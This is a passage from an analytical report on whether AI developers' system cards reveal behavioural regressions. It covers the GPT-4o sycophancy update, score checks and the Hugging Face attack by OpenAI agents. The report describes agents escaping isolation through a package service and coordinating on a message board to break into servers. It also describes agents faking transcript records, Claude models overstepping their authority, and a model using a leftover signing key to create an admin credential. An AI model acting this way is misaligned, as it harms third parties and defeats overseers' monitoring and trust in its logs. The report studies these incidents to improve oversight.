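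Re-tests work best for behaviour that is easy to provoke. A tester needs about 435 conversations with each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the behaviour's rate from 5% to 10%, at the usual 5% significance level. An outsider can run that many with a public tool such as Petri. Detecting a doubling of GPT-5.6 Sol's 0.135% rate of serious flags in coding would take about 17,000 tasks with each model, and a single coding task can involve hundreds of steps.

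Outsiders can run Petri's public scenarios on two Claude models to check whether a decline reported in the system card also appears there. A different result would show that the change depends on the choice of scenarios, as the UK AI Security Institute's supply-chain test did for Astra. It would not refute the card, because Anthropic's own audits use many more scenarios.

### Epoch AI's check of science scores

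The best evidence that developers' published scores are reliable comes from a test of ability. Epoch AI, a research organisation, ran eight leading models on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and compared the results with the scores the developers had published or endorsed.

| Model | Developer's score | Epoch's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 |
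| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 |

None of the differences was statistically significant, and Epoch concluded that systematic overstatement is rare. But its method could have missed modest exaggeration, because its standard errors were 2 to 3 points. A developer could have added about four points to its score, and in some cases six, without the difference becoming statistically significant.

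Mistral had not reported a score, so Epoch used one from a third party that the company had endorsed. Six of the other seven developers reported slightly higher scores than Epoch measured. The average gap across those seven is 1.1 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.9 to 3.1. This fits either no exaggeration or a small amount of it.

This makes it less likely that developers invent scores outright, but it doesn't show that their figures on misbehaviour are accurate. GPQA questions have known answers, while a grader has to judge whether a reply is deceptive. Outsiders can also get the GPQA questions, so a developer that inflated its score would risk exposure, but nobody outside OpenAI can rerun the 54,218 internal tasks behind its comparison of Astra and Sol.

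Recognising the test also helps a model less on GPQA, a science exam where it still has to find the answers, than on a test of honesty, where it only has to behave well for the moment. Epoch could check only published scores, so its result does not cover regressions that developers leave out.

### Forecasts from public conversations

Williams and colleagues tested whether outsiders could forecast misbehaviour without a developer's private traffic. They used WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users had received free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and agreed to the release of their anonymised chats. The researchers picked 100,000 of these conversations at random for each of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, had that model rewrite the last reply, and graded the results.

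The WildChat forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's recent traffic. If the true rate were 10 in 100,000, an average-sized error would put the WildChat forecast at about 24 or 4 in 100,000, and the forecast from OpenAI's traffic at about 18 or 6.

WildChat is therefore too rough for checking the rates in a card. Comparing two models on the same conversations should remove some of the error, since both face the same outdated mix of requests. The forecasts still identified the better of two models only 63.9% of the time, which is significantly better than guessing but would leave an auditor wrong more than a third of the time.

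Increases in rare behaviours are also hard to detect. Detecting a doubling takes about 20 incidents from the older model, so 100,000 conversations are enough only for behaviours that occur at least once in 5,000 replies.

Outsiders usually can't read a model's raw chain of thought, so the researchers also withheld it from the grader. The average error for misaligned behaviours rose from 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. Williams and colleagues also had OpenAI's own graders and could compare their forecasts with real traffic. An actual outside auditor would have to write new graders and would never learn how accurate the forecasts had been.

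OpenAI considers tests like this a promising complement to its own simulations. Their main advantage is that anyone can run them on models from several companies, which is hard to do with private traffic. But the WildChat conversations came from ChatGPT users, so the forecasts may work better for OpenAI's models than for Claude or Gemini. They are also all chats, so they are of little use for checking coding agents.

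### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known regression of 2025 reached users even though some of OpenAI's testers had sensed a problem. On 25 April, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model far more sycophantic. The model flattered users and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

In its account of what went wrong, OpenAI said that some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. But the company's standard tests looked good, and people in a small trial seemed to like the new version. None of the tests OpenAI used to approve launches measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the model based on the test and trial results, and later called this the wrong decision.

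User approval was a particularly poor check here because people often like a model that agrees with them. OpenAI had also started using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward in training, which it thought had weakened the signal that limited sycophancy.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy to its launch tests and to let volunteers try some models before release. It also said it would block a launch over behaviour problems even when the only evidence was qualitative. These changes are sensible, but they affect launch decisions rather than what readers of system cards learn. The update had no card of its own because OpenAI had treated it as a new version of an existing model. Even a full card would have missed the regression if it had contained only test scores. Developers could fix this by publishing testers' doubts next to the scores.

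### The Hugging Face attack

OpenAI published the GPT-5.6 card on 9 July 2026. On 11 July, its agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems, and the attack continued until 13 July. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its involvement on 21 July.

The agents were working on hacking exercises from ExploitGym. OpenAI had meant to isolate them from the internet and from each other. But the agents found that they could leave messages in Artifactory, an internal service that supplied their software packages, and they used flaws in it to get online. According to METR, roughly 1,200 agents used the main message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

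Two models took part. The main one was a research model about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI did not plan to release. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. In its technical report, OpenAI describes a smaller role for Sol. One Sol agent reproduced an exploit and ran code on a Hugging Face server, but failed to get wider access. Another copied part of a private dataset into a public one.

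OpenAI searched its transcripts for agents that had used the board and gave METR 1,074 transcripts from the research model and 122 from Sol. These counts do not show which model was more inclined to join, because they also depend on how many agents of each kind were running.

### What the GPT-5.6 card had conveyed

OpenAI correctly warned in the card of the kind of overstepping Sol showed in the attack, though Sol's actions there were on a larger scale. OpenAI also reassured readers that the absolute rates were low, but that gave them no idea how bad the worst cases could be.

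OpenAI had also written that Sol and Terra could not carry out autonomous attacks on well-defended targets from start to finish. The incident does not refute this, because other agents did much of the work that Sol's agents built on. But it does show that testing agents one at a time can miss what they can do together. METR found that the agents reached some milestones as a group that they could not have reached alone, partly because some of them gathered information for the group at the risk of failing their own tasks.

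OpenAI had warnings before it published the card. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run that was using Artifactory in this way, and they decided not to stop it. On 4 July, the agents' heavy use took Artifactory out of service. OpenAI mentioned none of these events in the card's summary or coding agents section.

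The omission may not have been deliberate. The leaders who dealt with the July outage did not realise that the message board existed, and the activity in May came from research models that the card did not cover. Customers still had good reason to want to know, because research models can share training methods with models on sale, and Sol agents also joined the message board.

A card for the research model might not have revealed the danger either if it had reported only the overall rate of unauthorised communication. When OpenAI later reviewed one of the model's training runs, it found that this rate had stayed fairly level while the more serious cases had risen sharply.

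The mix of tasks also mattered. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. A developer measuring ability might reasonably remove impossible tasks from its tests, but doing so would also remove much of the behaviour that led to the attack.

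### What the investigations left open

OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks. METR thinks they mainly wanted to understand the program that scored them, because they believed it would reject answers obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how answers were obtained.

The agents also tried to falsify the records of their work. METR found that roughly 7% of the transcripts it examined contained faked commands, always in small experiments. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors rely on. Both findings could be true, since METR and OpenAI may have looked at different records. Many figures in system cards come from graders that read transcripts, so a model that could falsify its transcripts would seem to misbehave less than it does.

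METR could not establish whether the misbehaviour was part of a broader pattern, which is what readers of the cards would most want to know. Its agreement with OpenAI covered seven questions and excluded that one. METR's staff also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation, to read most of the transcripts. They did not catch Sol lying but could not rule out that it had.

The attack is a poor guide to the risk for ordinary customers, because OpenAI had left out the safeguards that its products include. In a test OpenAI built afterwards, the tendency to compromise infrastructure could drop more than 100-fold with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. Customers would need the underlying rates to judge the remaining risk.

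### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. It now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or tests. It had not run those monitors on the ExploitGym tests, and estimates that its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

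CyberScoop reports that OpenAI will also run its safety benchmarks on models it does not release. That should help the company notice problems in models like the one behind the attack, but outsiders will benefit only if OpenAI publishes the results.

Incidents involving unreleased models may also be relevant to the next card. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in a separate test on 19 July, an internal model from the same family as Astra found a signing key that earlier agents had left behind and used it to create a new administrator credential. OpenAI points out that this model's post-training differed from Astra's, and post-training shapes much of a model's behaviour. The incident is therefore weak evidence about Astra, but it is a good reason to test Astra for the same behaviour.

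### Breaches by Claude models

The three breaches that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July 2026 dated back to April. The fourth, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January, is the most useful for judging the cards, because Anthropic published that model's card without knowing about the breach.

The Opus 4.6 card contained milder examples of the same problem, but its introduction played them down. Anthropic had seen the model overstep its authority but had not realised how serious this could become.

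The case of Mythos 5 is similar. The UK institute's finding in its card was only a partial warning of the unauthorised actions on the internet that the institute saw later, because the finding concerned safety research tasks.

A developer can take into account only the incidents it knows about. Anthropic took about seven months to discover the January breach. OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on Hugging Face within nine days of the first break-in, but Hugging Face had already detected and announced the intrusion. A card that reports no serious incidents is therefore reassuring only if the developer was monitoring the model closely.

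The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. METR wants developers to log incidents systematically and ideally have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones. Such a log would help readers check a card's claims, but the number of entries would be a poor measure of safety, because a company that looks harder will find more incidents.

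### Missed, or flagged and underrated

Some of these regressions were absent from what developers published at release, while others were there in milder form.

| Behaviour | What the developer told readers at release | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy in the GPT-4o update | No sycophancy test and no new card | Missed |
| Calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 | Nothing, because nobody had anticipated it | Missed |
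| Overstepping by Claude Opus 4.6 | Several examples, but no "concerning" issues | Flagged and underrated |
| Overstepping by GPT-5.6 Sol | More common than in GPT-5.5, but at low absolute rates | Flagged and underrated |
| Attacks by OpenAI's research model | No card, because OpenAI did not plan to release it | Outside the cards |

The two kinds of failure need different remedies. To catch regressions like the first two, developers have to search for behaviour they have no test for and take testers' unease seriously. More searching would not have helped much with Opus 4.6 or Sol, because the developers had already found the behaviour and misjudged its importance.

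These cases can't be used to estimate how often developers underrate a regression, because people go back to a card when something has gone wrong, and hardly anyone checks the warnings that weren't followed by a problem. But they do show why a low failure rate is weak reassurance. Suppose that 999 out of every 1,000 failures cost $100 each to repair and the last one costs $10 million. A card that gave the failure rate and a typical example would describe nearly every failure correctly but leave out 99% of the damage.
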